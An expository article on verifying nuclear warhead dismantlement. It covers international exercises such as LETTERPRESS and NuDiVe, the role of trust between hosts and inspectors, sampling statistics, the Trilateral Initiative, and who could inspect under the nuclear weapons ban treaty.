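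In December 2018 the IPNDV's group on declarations held a tabletop exercise in London using the rules of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, a 1990 agreement that limited tanks, artillery and other non-nuclear weapons. Its parties exchanged detailed lists of their forces and inspected one another's bases. The players applied the same approach to warheads at several sites. Marek Sobótka, a Polish colonel who helped to lead the group, reported that they had trouble with two things, finding criteria for choosing undeclared sites to visit and finding a way to check warheads inside containers. The second problem is much smaller with tanks, because inspectors can look at them and count them.

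Norway, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States had already held a field exercise as a smaller group, the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership, which built on the British–Norwegian work and on earlier British–American exercises. The exercise, called LETTERPRESS, took place in October 2017, after two years of preparation, at RAF Honington, a British air base that once stored nuclear weapons. The partnership's *Statement to be delivered on behalf of the QUAD* (2018), which Sweden read out to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members, describes the scenario.

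The exercise covered roughly steps 2 to 5, after the host withdraws its warheads from deployment and before it delivers them for dismantlement. The players tested managed access to nuclear-weapon facilities and the chain of custody through storage and transport. They also tried equipment and techniques for confirming that the host's declaration for the site was complete. In the scenario, some warheads were going to be dismantled and others would stay in service. The players simulated checking both groups and comparing them.

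That comparison could help with initialization, because a host is unlikely to keep decoys among its active warheads. But it would also bring inspectors near weapons that the host still depends on and has to protect, so the host will be more nervous about access than Torland, which was giving up its last bombs.

Searching for undeclared warheads also changes how a detector can fail, because a host can use heavy shielding to hide something in a supposedly empty crate. Shielding works against a host who is presenting a declared warhead, since it keeps the detector's light red. But a reading from an empty crate reveals nothing about a weapon, so inspectors may be able to use ordinary instruments without an information barrier, as the British inspectors did in 2009 for containers that were supposed to hold nothing radioactive.

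In the LETTERPRESS role-playing exercise, the inspectors belonged to a multinational body. Benz, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation*, judged that this body succeeded within the exercise and that states with and without nuclear weapons both contributed to the verification. They were part of the project, and their judgment concerns four friendly governments. Still, it goes beyond what Britain and Norway could show, because those two countries each had their own team and never had to agree on a joint finding.

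The planners also wanted to identify where hosts would have to change their own procedures to make verification possible. This was a sensible response to the British hosts' refusals in 2010. A base that had stored nuclear weapons was a better place to study this than the research institutes at Kjeller, which were not high-security sites. Britain took IPNDV members around the base when they came to London in 2018, so that countries outside the Quad could see such a site.

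In its third phase, the IPNDV turned to whole arsenals. Its members invented a nuclear-weapon state called Ipindovia, with 500 warheads. One working group studied how to verify that Ipindovia was reducing its arsenal to zero, and another studied how to verify that it was keeping to a limit of 500. Two more groups dealt with general concepts and technology.

Dismantling an arsenal poses a different problem from dismantling a single bomb. At 14 working days each, dismantling 500 warheads one after another would take 7,000 working days, or about 28 years. Real plants work on many at once. The United States dismantled 12,088 warheads between 1994 and 2023, according to official figures in the Hiroshima report, an average of about 400 a year. At that rate Ipindovia could finish in 15 months, but if each warhead took 14 working days, more than 20 would be in progress at any time. Inspectors would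 have to keep track of all of them, as well as the parts of those already dismantled. Even for one bomb, the glitter seals of 2009 took a long time to attach and check.

### A dismantlement in a radiation laboratory

Germany and France sponsored two exercises on verifying dismantlement, in 2019 and 2022, for members of the IPNDV. The exercises, called NuDiVe (Nuclear Disarmament Verification), took place in a radiation laboratory at the research centre in Jülich, western Germany, where access controls and safety rules already applied to everyone who entered.

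The 2019 exercise tested whether a host could dismantle a warhead and convince other countries that it had removed the nuclear material, while still protecting its secrets. NTI describes the exercise as a test of non-diversion, meaning proof that nobody has secretly taken any of the material. A host team from a fictional country removed simulated nuclear material from a mock warhead in real time, and worked with a team of inspectors to maintain the chain of custody throughout.

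The inspectors' task at Jülich was much like the one at Kjeller in 2009. The main differences were the setting and the participants, who came from several IPNDV members, both with and without nuclear weapons.

NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise* reports what some participants said afterwards. Steinar Høibråten, who had worked on the British–Norwegian exercises, led a team of inspectors. He thought that nobody could have learned the same lessons behind a desk, and that using the technology in practice had exposed difficulties the planners had not foreseen, such as managing time. The Norwegian inspectors of 2010 had also run short of time. Elaine Kanasewich, who served as a host and as leader of the inspectors, stressed how much trust the two sides needed. That need complicates verification, because countries that trusted each other completely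 would have little need for inspectors.

NTI concludes that states with and without nuclear weapons can work together on a dismantlement process with "credible and concrete verification measures". The exercises support the claim that such teams can work together, but they are weaker evidence that the measures would detect cheating, because NTI does not mention any attempt by the hosts to smuggle material out. The participants wanted to look next at the disposal of nuclear material, large numbers of warheads, and inspections in "hostile environments".

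### Measurements on nuclear material in Belgium

Mock warheads are of little use for testing instruments, since a detector that recognizes a stand-in may fail on plutonium or uranium. In 2019 the Belgian Nuclear Research Centre therefore ran a technology demonstration for the IPNDV, which lasted ten days according to NTI. Participants from several member countries tested different ways of confirming that nuclear material was present or absent. Alex Walker, a British official in the technology group, said beforehand that it would be the partnership's first demonstration to use nuclear material.

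CBRNE Central (2020), a news site on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear defence, lists the trial among five exercises and demonstrations in the second phase. In another, at the Canadian nuclear site Chalk River, members watched experimental techniques for recognizing weapons-grade material. In a third, the Dutch research organization TNO demonstrated methods of detecting high explosive, which participants in the 2017 walkthrough had identified as a weak point. The other two were the first NuDiVe exercise and the tabletop exercise in Utrecht.

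Neither NTI nor CBRNE Central gives detection or error rates for the Belgian trial, the figures a treaty negotiator would need most. A method might recognize bare plutonium every time but miss it inside a shielded container, or detect all real material but also raise false alarms over empty boxes. Without rates for both missed material and false alarms, readers can't tell which technique did best or whether any was good enough to use.

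Britain and Norway had tested their information barrier on plutonium seven years before the Belgian trial, so measuring real material was not new. The trial was useful for comparing several methods in one place and for showing more countries how those methods perform. That should help non-weapon states judge technical claims for themselves, which the Norwegians had wanted from the start.

### What is new since Britain and Norway

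The clearest advance is the wider range of questions studied. Before LETTERPRESS, joint work between states with and without nuclear weapons had mostly tracked objects that the host chose to declare. The Quad and the IPNDV added the search for undeclared warheads, the warheads that stay in service, the movement of weapons between sites and the final disposal of the parts. Joint work now also covers whole arsenals, although so far only in scenarios.

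The later work repeated several earlier findings with more countries, which makes those findings more reliable. They are that mixed teams can plan and carry out an inspection without any non-weapon state learning how to build a bomb, that information barriers are essential but not ready, and that practical details such as time, staffing and the meaning of words cause more trouble than people expect from the written plan. Switzerland and the United States made a stronger claim in 2024, writing that the partnership had "successfully identified a substantial toolkit" for verifying the dismantlement of warheads. Identifying tools is a smaller achievement than showing that they work, and Dunn had already cautioned that their usefulness would depend on how they perform with actual nuclear weapons.

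Each exercise has also been realistic in only some respects. LETTERPRESS used a real weapons base. NuDiVe had a working radiation laboratory and two teams under time pressure, but its nuclear material was simulated. The Belgian trial used real nuclear material, but to compare instruments rather than rehearse an inspection. A more demanding test would combine these elements by having inspectors use an information barrier on plutonium at a guarded site while the hosts tried to deceive them. Uncooperative hosts have had less attention than they deserve. The walkthrough assumed full cooperation, and in 2022 the members still listed hostile inspections as future work, twelve years after Britain and Norway had rehearsed a visit to an unhelpful host.

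## How sure can an outside inspector be that nothing was diverted?

An inspector can be fairly sure that a declared object went through the declared steps, but never certain, because workers take the warhead apart out of the inspector's sight. *Trust in Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (Bowen, Elbahtimy and colleagues, 2018) argues that complete verification is technically impossible. Inspectors therefore have to judge what they did not see, and their opinion of the host can influence that judgment.

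### Trusting the host and checking the evidence

Bowen and colleagues at King's College London studied that influence with British and Norwegian partners. They distinguish confidence, which is a judgment based on evidence such as an intact seal, from trust, which is a positive expectation about the other side's motives and intentions.

Norway and the United Kingdom pointed out in 2015 that a state may trust a partner highly yet have little ability to detect a change in its behaviour, or distrust a partner yet be confident of catching it if it cheats. They concluded that a verification system must be able to produce high confidence whatever the level of trust. That standard is sensible because a treaty has to keep working when relations worsen.

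The two governments warned that inspectors who become familiar with their hosts can mistake trust for confidence in the process. Familiarity with the plant is useful, however, because inspectors who know its routine can notice departures from it. Across the Torland exercises, the inspectors gained confidence from keeping custody of the bomb, understanding the plant's operations and having a host who volunteered help. They lost confidence when the host's information was ambiguous or inconsistent. A host's helpfulness mostly affects trust, whereas custody and knowledge of the plant provide evidence about where the plutonium went.

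### Students and a broken chain of custody

The student exercises that began in 2013 gave King's a way to study this question. The players were British, American, German, Russian, Egyptian and South African university students. Reistad (2016), in *Disarmament Verification*, counted eight exercises in Norway by late 2016. The students attended lectures, then received background papers and a briefing on the treaty, the inspection procedures and the rules of access, because the organizers wanted to minimize confusion about the exercise itself.

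Brunts (2020), who reviewed the King's book for the history network H-War, describes a scenario in which the chain of custody at a fictional dismantlement plant had already broken. The inspectors visited the plant, discussed the possible causes with the hosts and negotiated over whether they could accept the gap. The problem was well chosen because nobody had observed what happened during the gap, so the inspectors had to decide how far to believe the hosts.

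The researchers controlled the technical information, which should affect confidence, and the human factors, which should affect trust. They then used questionnaires, interviews, focus groups, observation and feedback during play to look for effects on the inspectors' overall assessment.

Bowen and colleagues concluded that trust plays a "subtle but powerful role", and that it would be "reductive, and even dangerous" to treat verification as purely technical. King's College London's *Strengthening Global Nuclear Security*, an account of the research's impact written for a national assessment of universities, adds that the relationship between hosts and inspectors can influence technical assessments and could be manipulated. A host that has to explain a gap might therefore benefit from winning the inspectors' goodwill. King's also reports that AWE, the British weapons laboratory, adjusted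 its programme to take account of human factors.

Allen, Bowen and colleagues (2016) based *Exploring the Role of Trust in Verifying Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement* on six of the simulations and describe the data as qualitative. Such data can show that trust entered the inspectors' reasoning, but they are poor evidence of how often it would lead professional inspectors to a wrong conclusion. Bowen and colleagues also acknowledge that adversarial relationships and deception need further study. Brunts expects human factors to matter far more in those conditions. But inspectors who distrust a host might also stop giving it the benefit of the doubt, and the greater danger would then be a false accusation.

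### Two allies and real nuclear material

The United States and the United Kingdom had already held a more technically demanding exercise in 2010 and 2011. A 1958 agreement allows them to exchange classified information about nuclear weapons, so the teams could work with sensitive objects without breaking the law if a protective measure failed. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Joint U.S.-U.K. Report on Technical Cooperation for Arms Control* describes the exercise. After negotiating for 18 months as fictional countries, the teams met in November 2011 at Burghfield, an operational British weapons plant. The hosts dismantled a realistic mock warhead that contained real nuclear material and simulated explosive. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) identifies the countries as Tachonia, played by the American inspectors, and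 Avalonia, played by the British hosts.

The teams put a controlled boundary, called the Room-within-a-Room, around the dismantlement work. It combined cameras, seals, unique identifiers, panels that would show tampering, and radiation detectors at the exits. This design was similar to what Cliff and colleagues had recommended after the seals peeled off the walls at Kjeller. *The 'Room within a Room' Concept for Monitored Warhead Dismantlement* (2014) concludes that the approach is effective but that its individual technologies need more development.

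The two sides disagreed about who had a say in authentication, the inspectors' checks on the equipment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* (2016) quotes Hauck and Russell's account. The inspectors did not expect to have to justify their checks or their advice on whether to use a device. The hosts expected an equal stake, partly because a badly handled check could make an honest country appear to have broken the treaty. The inspectors found the hosts' requests for reasons "intrusive and controlling" and rebuffed them, which made the hosts less sure that the inspectors sincerely wanted to cooperate.

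Hauck and Russell write that the hosts lost confidence, but by the King's definitions the hosts lost trust, because they had changed their minds about the inspectors' motives. The quarrel arose between close allies who were allowed to share secrets, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty's ban on helping others build a bomb cannot explain it. A treaty could prevent some of this friction by stating in advance which checks the inspectors may make alone and which they must explain.

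The organizers concluded that a conflict was "inherent" in letting the host certify equipment and the inspectors authenticate it. They still judged that monitoring warheads, their components and sensitive processes was technically feasible, although they listed many unsolved problems of classification, access, technology and law.

Earlier visits between the two countries had shown that the way a host answers questions can make inspectors doubtful. At Burghfield in 2002, the plant let selected, briefed employees talk to the American visitors, and the employees revealed no sensitive information despite some searching questions. At Pantex in 2006, employees gave scripted answers, which protected secrets but made the British visitors wonder at first whether these people really worked there. The visitors became more confident as they received more information.

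During a two-week exercise at Burghfield in 2008, inspectors worked in shifts, and the organizers found that each team needed to brief the next one carefully. If one shift notices a damaged seal and doesn't mention it, the next may record the damage as new or assume that someone has already explained it.

### Looking for what is missing

Even honest, well-briefed inspectors need a measurement that would reveal a diversion. In the simplest case, one container holding a warhead enters the dismantlement area and two come out, one with the nuclear material and one with the explosive. The British and American experts considered several tests of those two containers.

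The easiest test is to confirm that a container declared to hold nuclear material does hold some, but this provides little evidence about diversion. If a warhead contains 4 kilograms of plutonium and the detector shows a green light for anything over 1 kilogram, a host could remove a kilogram and still pass.

Checking the explosive's container for nuclear material is more useful, because none should be there. But shielded plutonium could still go unnoticed.

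The most decisive test would show that all the nuclear material that arrived is in the declared container at the end. Inspectors can infer this by searching everywhere else, as the British team did with its sweeps at Kjeller. The National Nuclear Security Administration notes that this depends on being able to define and measure "everywhere", including whatever is still in the room. Inspectors could instead measure all the material directly, but the technology for that is not fully developed, and the measurement could reveal how much plutonium a warhead contains, which may be secret.

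### Checking 10 containers out of 100

With many warheads to process, inspectors may have time to measure only some of the containers. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose that a store holds 100 containers and that 5 of them are false, with nuclear material missing. The inspectors choose 10 at random, after the host can no longer change the contents. If their detector never makes a mistake, the chance that they find none of the false containers is

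(95 ÷ 100) × (94 ÷ 99) × … × (86 ÷ 91) ≈ 0.58

They therefore have about a 42% chance of finding at least one. To raise that to 95%, they would have to check 45 containers.

Real detectors make mistakes. Suppose each measurement has a 20% chance of passing a false container and a 2% chance of failing a genuine one.

| Containers checked (illustrative) | Finds at least one of the 5 false ones, with a perfect detector | The same, if the detector misses 20% of false ones | Honest host gets at least one false alarm |
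|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42% | 35% | 18% |
| 45 | 95% | 90% | 60% |
| 56 | 99% | 95% | 68% |

To get back to a 95% chance of detection, the inspectors have to check 56 containers instead of 45. But with that many checks, they would probably raise at least one false alarm against an honest host. On average, an honest host would get about one red light in 56 checks and the cheating host about three, so a single red light would not reliably show whether the host had cheated.

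The inspectors could measure again after a red light and object only if the second light is also red. The chance of wrongly accusing the honest host would fall from 68% to about 2%, but the chance of catching the cheat would also fall, from 95% to about 89%. Those figures assume the errors are random. If heavy packaging caused the first wrong reading, it will probably cause another.

The number of false containers matters even more. If only one of the 100 is false, 45 perfect checks have a 45% chance of finding it, and the inspectors would need 95 checks for a 95% chance. The parties to a treaty therefore have to decide how small a diversion they need to catch before anyone can calculate the sample size.

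Statistics cannot determine how much uncertainty governments should accept. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* recalls a similar dispute in the 1963 test-ban talks over the number of on-site inspections. The numbers governments proposed were political judgments about acceptable uncertainty. The talks did not produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed that year left out underground tests, because a ban on those would have required the inspections.

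### When one trick defeats several safeguards

Inspectors can combine measurements with seals and cameras, and the combination can be much harder to get past than any one safeguard. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a thief has a 10% chance of getting past the seals, a 20% chance of getting past the cameras and a 20% chance of getting past the radiation detectors. If these chances are independent, the thief has a 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4% chance of getting past all three, or one in 250.

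However, a single trick may defeat several instruments at once. Cutting the power, for example, could stop both the cameras and the door detectors. At Kjeller in 2009, the hosts supplied all the instruments, so a dishonest host could have rigged several in advance.

If there is a 5% chance that the host has found a trick that defeats all three safeguards, the overall chance of an undetected theft is

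0.05 + (0.95 × 0.004) ≈ 5.4%

This is more than 13 times the earlier figure. Halving the failure rate of every safeguard would reduce it only to about 5%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared weakness. It would be better to add a safeguard that the same trick could not defeat, such as the glitter seals of 2009, which need no electricity.

Misplaced trust can also weaken several safeguards at once. An inspector who has come to like the hosts may accept innocent explanations for a peeling seal, a gap in the camera footage and an odd reading. Each explanation may be plausible, but the inspector has then discounted three warnings because of the same trust in the hosts. Having someone who has never met the hosts review the evidence would reduce this risk.

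### What an inspector could sign

In a 2005 measurement exercise called Rocky Ridge, American and British experts compared their readings of various objects with declarations about them. For each declaration, they agreed on whether the readings were consistent with it, inconsistent with it, or inconclusive. The organizers revealed what the objects were only after the experts had made these judgments. Similar wording would suit a treaty's inspectors, since they could call readings "consistent with the declaration" without claiming that the declaration is true.

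An inspector could conclude with high confidence, at most, that a declared object passed through a declared process with no sign of diversion. The inspectors reported roughly this in 2009. The evidence is direct because inspectors can themselves examine the seals, review the footage and measure the containers. Exercises can also test this conclusion if the organizers let the hosts try to cheat.

To certify that the object was a warhead, inspectors also need evidence of what it was before they took custody. Suppose, for example, that they put the chance that custody held at 90% and, independently, the chance that the object was genuine at the start at 70%. The chance that they followed a real warhead throughout is then 63%, and perfect custody would raise it only to 70%. Much of the evidence of what the object was is indirect, such as the host's records or the argument that a state would not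 put decoys on its deployed missiles.

The weakest evidence is for the claim that the state has no other warheads. The sampling calculation above does not help, because an undeclared warhead is not on the list to be sampled. Inspectors could sample sites instead, but they would need some reason to choose one building in a large country over another. Yet AWE wrote in an early study that treaty parties would need high confidence both that warheads were being dismantled and that no one was concealing or producing others. In *Developing a System Evaluation Methodology for a Warhead Monitoring System*, Chen, Dale and colleagues also include confidence that declarations are complete in their method for judging a monitoring system.

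*A Discrete Event Simulation Approach to Nuclear Arms Enterprise Modeling and Analysis* (2024) simulates a fictional country's whole nuclear arsenal through deployment, storage, maintenance and dismantlement. The researchers know where every simulated weapon is, so they can compare what inspectors would infer with the truth, which is impossible in a real inspection. McNeill, Borgo and colleagues use games to study similar questions in *Gameful Simulations for Exploring Nuclear Arms Control Treaty Verification* (2024). They note that even a state committed to compliance will probably want to disclose as little as possible, so gaps in its declarations are weak evidence that it is hiding warheads. Inspectors could certify that they had found no undeclared warheads at the sites they visited, but governments would have to judge the rest of the country from other evidence, including their own intelligence.

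## Who would do the inspecting under a real treaty?

Inspectors have never verified the dismantlement of a warhead under a treaty, so no government has had to decide who would do it. The inspectors could come from a rival weapon state, a mixed group of countries or an international agency, or a disarming state could invite observers on its own terms. If more countries take part, more of the world will probably believe the result, but the host can show the inspectors less. The most workable arrangement is probably for a small group of inspectors to work near the warheads and for an agency to take over once the plutonium no longer reveals the warhead's design.

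| Inspectors | What they could see | Who would control the equipment | Who would believe the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival weapon state | Potentially the most, within the limits of military secrecy | Both sides, under rules they negotiate | Mainly the two governments |
| A mixed team | Closed containers, seals and the lights on an information barrier | The host, with the team checking parts it picks at random | The team's own countries and those that trust them |
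| An international agency | The same near warheads, and full measurements once the material is no longer secret | The host at first, the agency later | Probably most of the agency's members |
| Invited observers | Whatever the host offers | Mostly the host | Anyone whom the published data and the observers convince |

### Two rivals

A rival makes a credible inspector because nobody suspects it of wanting to help the host cheat. American inspectors, for example, would have good reason to look for a trick before reporting that Russia had dismantled a warhead. They would also know from their own country's weapons what a warhead should look like. Because each country both hosts and inspects, each knows that if it obstructs inspections, the other can do the same.

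Two rivals inspecting each other may both want to preserve the treaty, and might then settle a suspicious finding in private. Other countries would have to trust their account, because even a zero-knowledge test convinces only those who took part. A rival's inspectors also pose the greatest risk to the host's military secrets, because a weapons designer would learn more from a glimpse of an uncovered tool than a Norwegian seismologist would.

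Inspection in pairs becomes unwieldy as more countries join. If each of the five weapon states sent its own team to each of the others, there would be 20 sets of visits to arrange. With all nine nuclear-armed countries, there would be 72. The legal advantage would shrink too, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only five weapon states, and its ban on assistance would also cover inspectors from India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

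### Inspectors from countries without the bomb

The political case for including non-weapon states starts from the bargain they made in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Hibbs (2024), in *IAEA Safeguards and Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, the restraint of the treaty's 186 non-weapon states rests partly on an understanding that disarmament will come in the long term. They therefore have a stake in finding out whether disarmament is happening. Article VI supports their political case for taking part but doesn't give anyone the right to enter a weapons plant.

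Inspectors from non-nuclear-weapon states could make the result easier to believe, depending on which countries they come from. Half of the IPNDV's members belong to NATO, and Russia would probably give little weight to a team of Britain's allies confirming that Britain had dismantled its warheads. A team that included Brazil, Indonesia and Kazakhstan would be harder to dismiss.

Inspectors from non-nuclear-weapon states would also bring useful skills. Maintaining a chain of custody is close to what civilian nuclear inspectors already do with seals, cameras and material accounting. People who have never worked in a weapons laboratory may also question habits that insiders take for granted, as the Norwegians did with the British.

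The most serious worry is that secrets will leak. An inspector's nationality makes no difference while the equipment works, because a Norwegian and an American see the same green light. Nationality matters when something goes wrong, as in 2009, when inspectors took readings unsupervised. With a real warhead, the same mistake might expose a military secret to an inspector from either country, but if the inspector were Norwegian, it might also put both governments in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

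A treaty could reduce this danger by dividing up the work. Inspectors from non-weapon states could attach seals, watch the doors, read the lights and choose at random which containers and spare parts to test. Only weapon-state inspectors would handle a module that might still hold raw measurements. Choosing the items at random stops a cheat from preparing for a particular test, and it requires no knowledge of warhead design.

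Training inspectors also carries a proliferation risk, because to judge whether a test works they have to learn how a warhead differs from a decoy and how a host might hide plutonium. A country that trained fifty inspectors would gain knowledge that helped a little if it later wanted a bomb, and more if it wanted to deceive inspectors at home. But it would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already watches for diversion of both in non-weapon states. A treaty could reduce the risk, but not remove it, by accepting inspectors only from countries in good standing with the agency.

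Negotiating with more countries would probably also take longer, because each would have its own demands. But the inspectors do not have to come from the countries that write the treaty. Two weapon states could agree on the terms and then ask others to help carry them out, as the United States and Russia nearly did in the 1990s.

### The Trilateral Initiative

In September 1996, the American energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, the Russian atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, and the head of the IAEA, Hans Blix, agreed to study how the agency could verify plutonium from dismantled weapons. Both countries had more plutonium than they needed, and their presidents wanted to show the world that it would not go back into warheads. The United States had already let the agency inspect some surplus material in unclassified forms, but inspecting material still in classified forms, such as pits, was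 a new problem.

The agency's usual methods, such as weighing and sampling, would have revealed too much. Its inspectors come from many countries, so Article I and the two governments' secrecy laws applied. The governments could have waited until their plants had turned the pits into plain metal or oxide, but that would have taken many years and left the plutonium unmonitored in the meantime.

The three partners chose to test sealed containers for three attributes behind an information barrier. The container had to hold plutonium, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 had to be below 0.1, and the mass had to be above an agreed minimum. The first two tests used gamma rays, much like the later British–Norwegian device. The mass test also needed neutrons. Plutonium-240 often emits two or more neutrons at the same instant, and by counting these groups, a detector can estimate how much plutonium-240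 is present. The gamma rays give its share of the total, so

total plutonium = mass of plutonium-240 ÷ share of plutonium-240

If a container held 0.24 kilograms of plutonium-240, and that isotope made up 6% of the plutonium, the total would be 4 kilograms. The inspectors would see only a pass or fail for each attribute, not these numbers. The equipment would shut down if anyone opened it during a measurement. Once a container had passed, the agency would rely on seals and cameras to track it.

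The partners had two buildings in mind, a new store at Mayak in the Urals and a converted reactor building at Savannah River in South Carolina. They also drafted a model agreement that each country could adapt and sign with the agency. Each country would decide what material to submit but could not take it back for weapons, and monitoring would continue even while the material was in a secret form.

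In September 2002, the three partners declared the task complete. Neither country signed the agreement or submitted any classified material under it. The reasons were mostly political. The agreement was voluntary, the two presidents who had backed the work were out of office, and their successors did not take it up. The storage site and measuring equipment were not ready either. Russia did not open the Mayak store until late 2003, and Russian weapons scientists first demonstrated a prototype of the AVNG measuring system in 2009.

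The initiative showed that two weapon states and an agency with inspectors from non-weapon states could agree on most of a method and its legal terms. It did not deal with dismantlement, since the agency would have started with pits already removed from their warheads. A plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium could also have passed all three tests. This mattered less than it would in a warhead treaty, because the aim was to keep plutonium out of weapons, and sealing a lump serves that aim as well as sealing a pit.

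### When the IAEA could take over

Hibbs thinks the IAEA could in principle verify disarmament, but its member states would first have to authorize the work and find the staff, money and technology. They might decide against giving the agency a formal role.

He divides the process into an opening stage of declarations, a middle stage of dismantlement and disposal, and an end state in which inspectors check known sites and stocks. The agency's job would be easier the later it joined, because the end state resembles its routine inspections. If it joined while the material could still reveal a weapon's design, or had to work in places containing a lot of weapons information, it would face the problems that the Trilateral Initiative tried to solve.

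One solution he suggests is a separate arrangement for the early stage. Inspectors from weapon states, or a mixed team, could account for everything due for disarmament and erase or mask any sign of weapon design before the IAEA took over. However, the IAEA would inherit their mistakes. If they had accepted a decoy, the agency would go on guarding it as if it were real.

### The authority in the ban treaty

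The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, often called the ban treaty, has been in force since 2021 and is the only global treaty that sets out a procedure for nuclear-armed states to disarm under verification. The text is in the NPT Briefing Book's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Under Article 4, a nuclear-armed state can disarm first and then join, and an authority checks afterwards that the weapons programme has gone, much as the IAEA did in South Africa. Or the state can join while it still has weapons and follow a timetable:

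1. It takes the weapons off operational status immediately.
2. Within 60 days, it submits a plan with dates for eliminating its whole weapons programme, including the facilities.
3. It negotiates the plan with a "competent international authority", and the treaty's members vote on it at their next meeting.
4. It destroys the weapons within 10 years at most, which the members can extend by up to five.
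5. By the time it finishes, it starts negotiating an agreement for the IAEA to inspect its nuclear material. That agreement must take effect within 18 months, and the state then declares that it has met its obligations.

The ten-year limit, which the members chose in 2022, would be tight for the largest arsenals. The United States has more than 5,000 warheads. At its past average of about 400 a year, it would need over 12 years to dismantle them, and inspections would slow the work.

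Article 4 lets the members designate one body or several as the authority, so the IAEA, a new organization or a panel of weapon-state specialists could all qualify. The article does not specify what inspectors may measure or how the host may protect its secrets. The treaty forbids its members to help anyone make nuclear weapons, so the authority would face the same conflict between access and secrecy as Norway did.

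If a nuclear-armed state joined before the members had designated an authority, the UN Secretary-General would have to call an extraordinary meeting. In 2022 the members decided to study the question further and gave it to a working group led by Mexico and New Zealand. They also set up a scientific advisory group of up to 15 people. Waiting makes some sense, because a body suited to North Korea's programme might not suit France's. But recruiting and training inspectors takes years, and the first plan would be due in 60 days.

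The treaty adds that the disarming state should pay for verification. This spares small members a large bill, but it lets the disarming state pressure its inspectors by paying late. The members could prevent that by collecting the money in advance.

Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026) reported that governments wanted progress on verification going into the treaty's first Review Conference, held in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). In *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* (2026), the Japanese disarmament campaigner Akira Kawasaki lists verification among the subjects on which the conference made progress. It is not yet clear whether any of the decisions designates an authority.

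All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted the conference, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press story. The treaty's 75 members, none of which has warheads to inspect, attended along with 26 countries that have signed but not ratified it and 46 observer countries.

### Counting plutonium instead of warheads

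An authority without weapons experts might do better not to inspect warheads. *Projects on Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2025), a list of work by the arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig, summarizes a scheme he published in 2021 for a state that joins the ban treaty while it still has nuclear weapons. The state moves the weapons into a closed segment of its nuclear complex, where all the dismantlement takes place, and declares only the total amount of fissile material inside. Workers take the weapons apart in private and convert the material into unclassified forms. Inspectors measure the material that comes out, which should eventually add up to the declared total.

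This largely avoids the initialization problem for a state that is giving up everything. Torland would gain nothing by sending a plain lump of plutonium through the segment in place of its bomb, because the bomb's own plutonium would still have to come out. Inspectors from any country could take part because they would never measure a secret object.

The scheme is vulnerable to measurement error and to a false initial declaration. If a state declares 1,000 kilograms of plutonium and inspectors can measure the total to within 1%, they could not distinguish measurement error from a shortfall of 10 kilograms, which is enough for two warheads with 4 kilograms each. If Torland had kept one bomb outside the segment and left that bomb's plutonium out of the declaration, the totals would still match. The scheme is also less useful for a treaty that limits warheads without abolishing them, because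 the state could feed in spare plutonium and keep its weapons.

Podvig also edited a 2022 study of the ban treaty for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). According to the summary in UNIDIR's *Nuclear disarmament verification*, disarmament under the treaty would be cooperative and would transform the disarming state, so the technical tools would mainly serve to let that state demonstrate its commitment. South Africa fits this description, but a country whose government changed halfway through a ten-year plan might not. Inspectors would then need evidence that did not depend on cooperation.

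### A state that invites its own observers

In *Verification Without a Treaty* (2025), Tamara Patton and Podvig apply the idea of demonstration to countries that have no treaty to comply with. Binding agreements have become harder to negotiate, but states still make unilateral promises, such as to stop testing nuclear weapons, stop producing fissile material or limit deployments. Without agreed inspections, other countries often cannot tell whether a state is keeping its promises.

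Under what Patton and Podvig call demonstrative verification, a state sets out to prove that it is keeping its promise. According to UNIDIR's summary, this requires a detailed protocol for the checks and evidence from open data instead of intelligence estimates. Independent observers could also take part.

A host that writes the rules can exclude the building where it keeps the weapons. It can also stop the visits whenever they become awkward, without breaking any obligation. The observers have some leverage, because they can refuse to endorse a protocol that is too easy to cheat, or leave and say why. The credibility of the findings therefore depends heavily on the observers' reputations. Observers who are independent of the host, and who choose which rooms to visit and when, would be much more persuasive than a friendly delegation guided by the host.

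The approach suits some commitments better than others. To show that a base no longer holds nuclear weapons, a state can open the rooms and let inspectors take ordinary radiation readings, since an empty room cannot reveal a warhead design. UNIDIR rehearsed such an inspection in March 2023 at a former air-defence site near Menzingen in Switzerland. Its partners included the Swiss armed forces and Princeton University, and Norway, Switzerland and the Netherlands supported the project. Like the British–Norwegian exercises, it gave countries without nuclear weapons practical work, but without the risk of leaking a design.

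Dismantling a warhead in front of invited observers would be much harder. The host would still need an information barrier, and the observers would have even less reason to trust one that the host alone had chosen. But demonstration could help fill the gap New START left. If Moscow and Washington each said they were staying within the old limits, either could start opening bases to prove it without waiting for the other.

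### Preparing before anyone negotiates

Governments have discussed these choices in two United Nations expert groups, in 2018–2019 and 2022–2023. The first included experts from Russia and China, which have mostly stayed out of the IPNDV's work. Both groups reached consensus on their reports, which cover concepts and principles and leave the choice of inspectors to a future treaty. The result is modest, but it shows that Russia, China and the United States could agree on a text about the subject.

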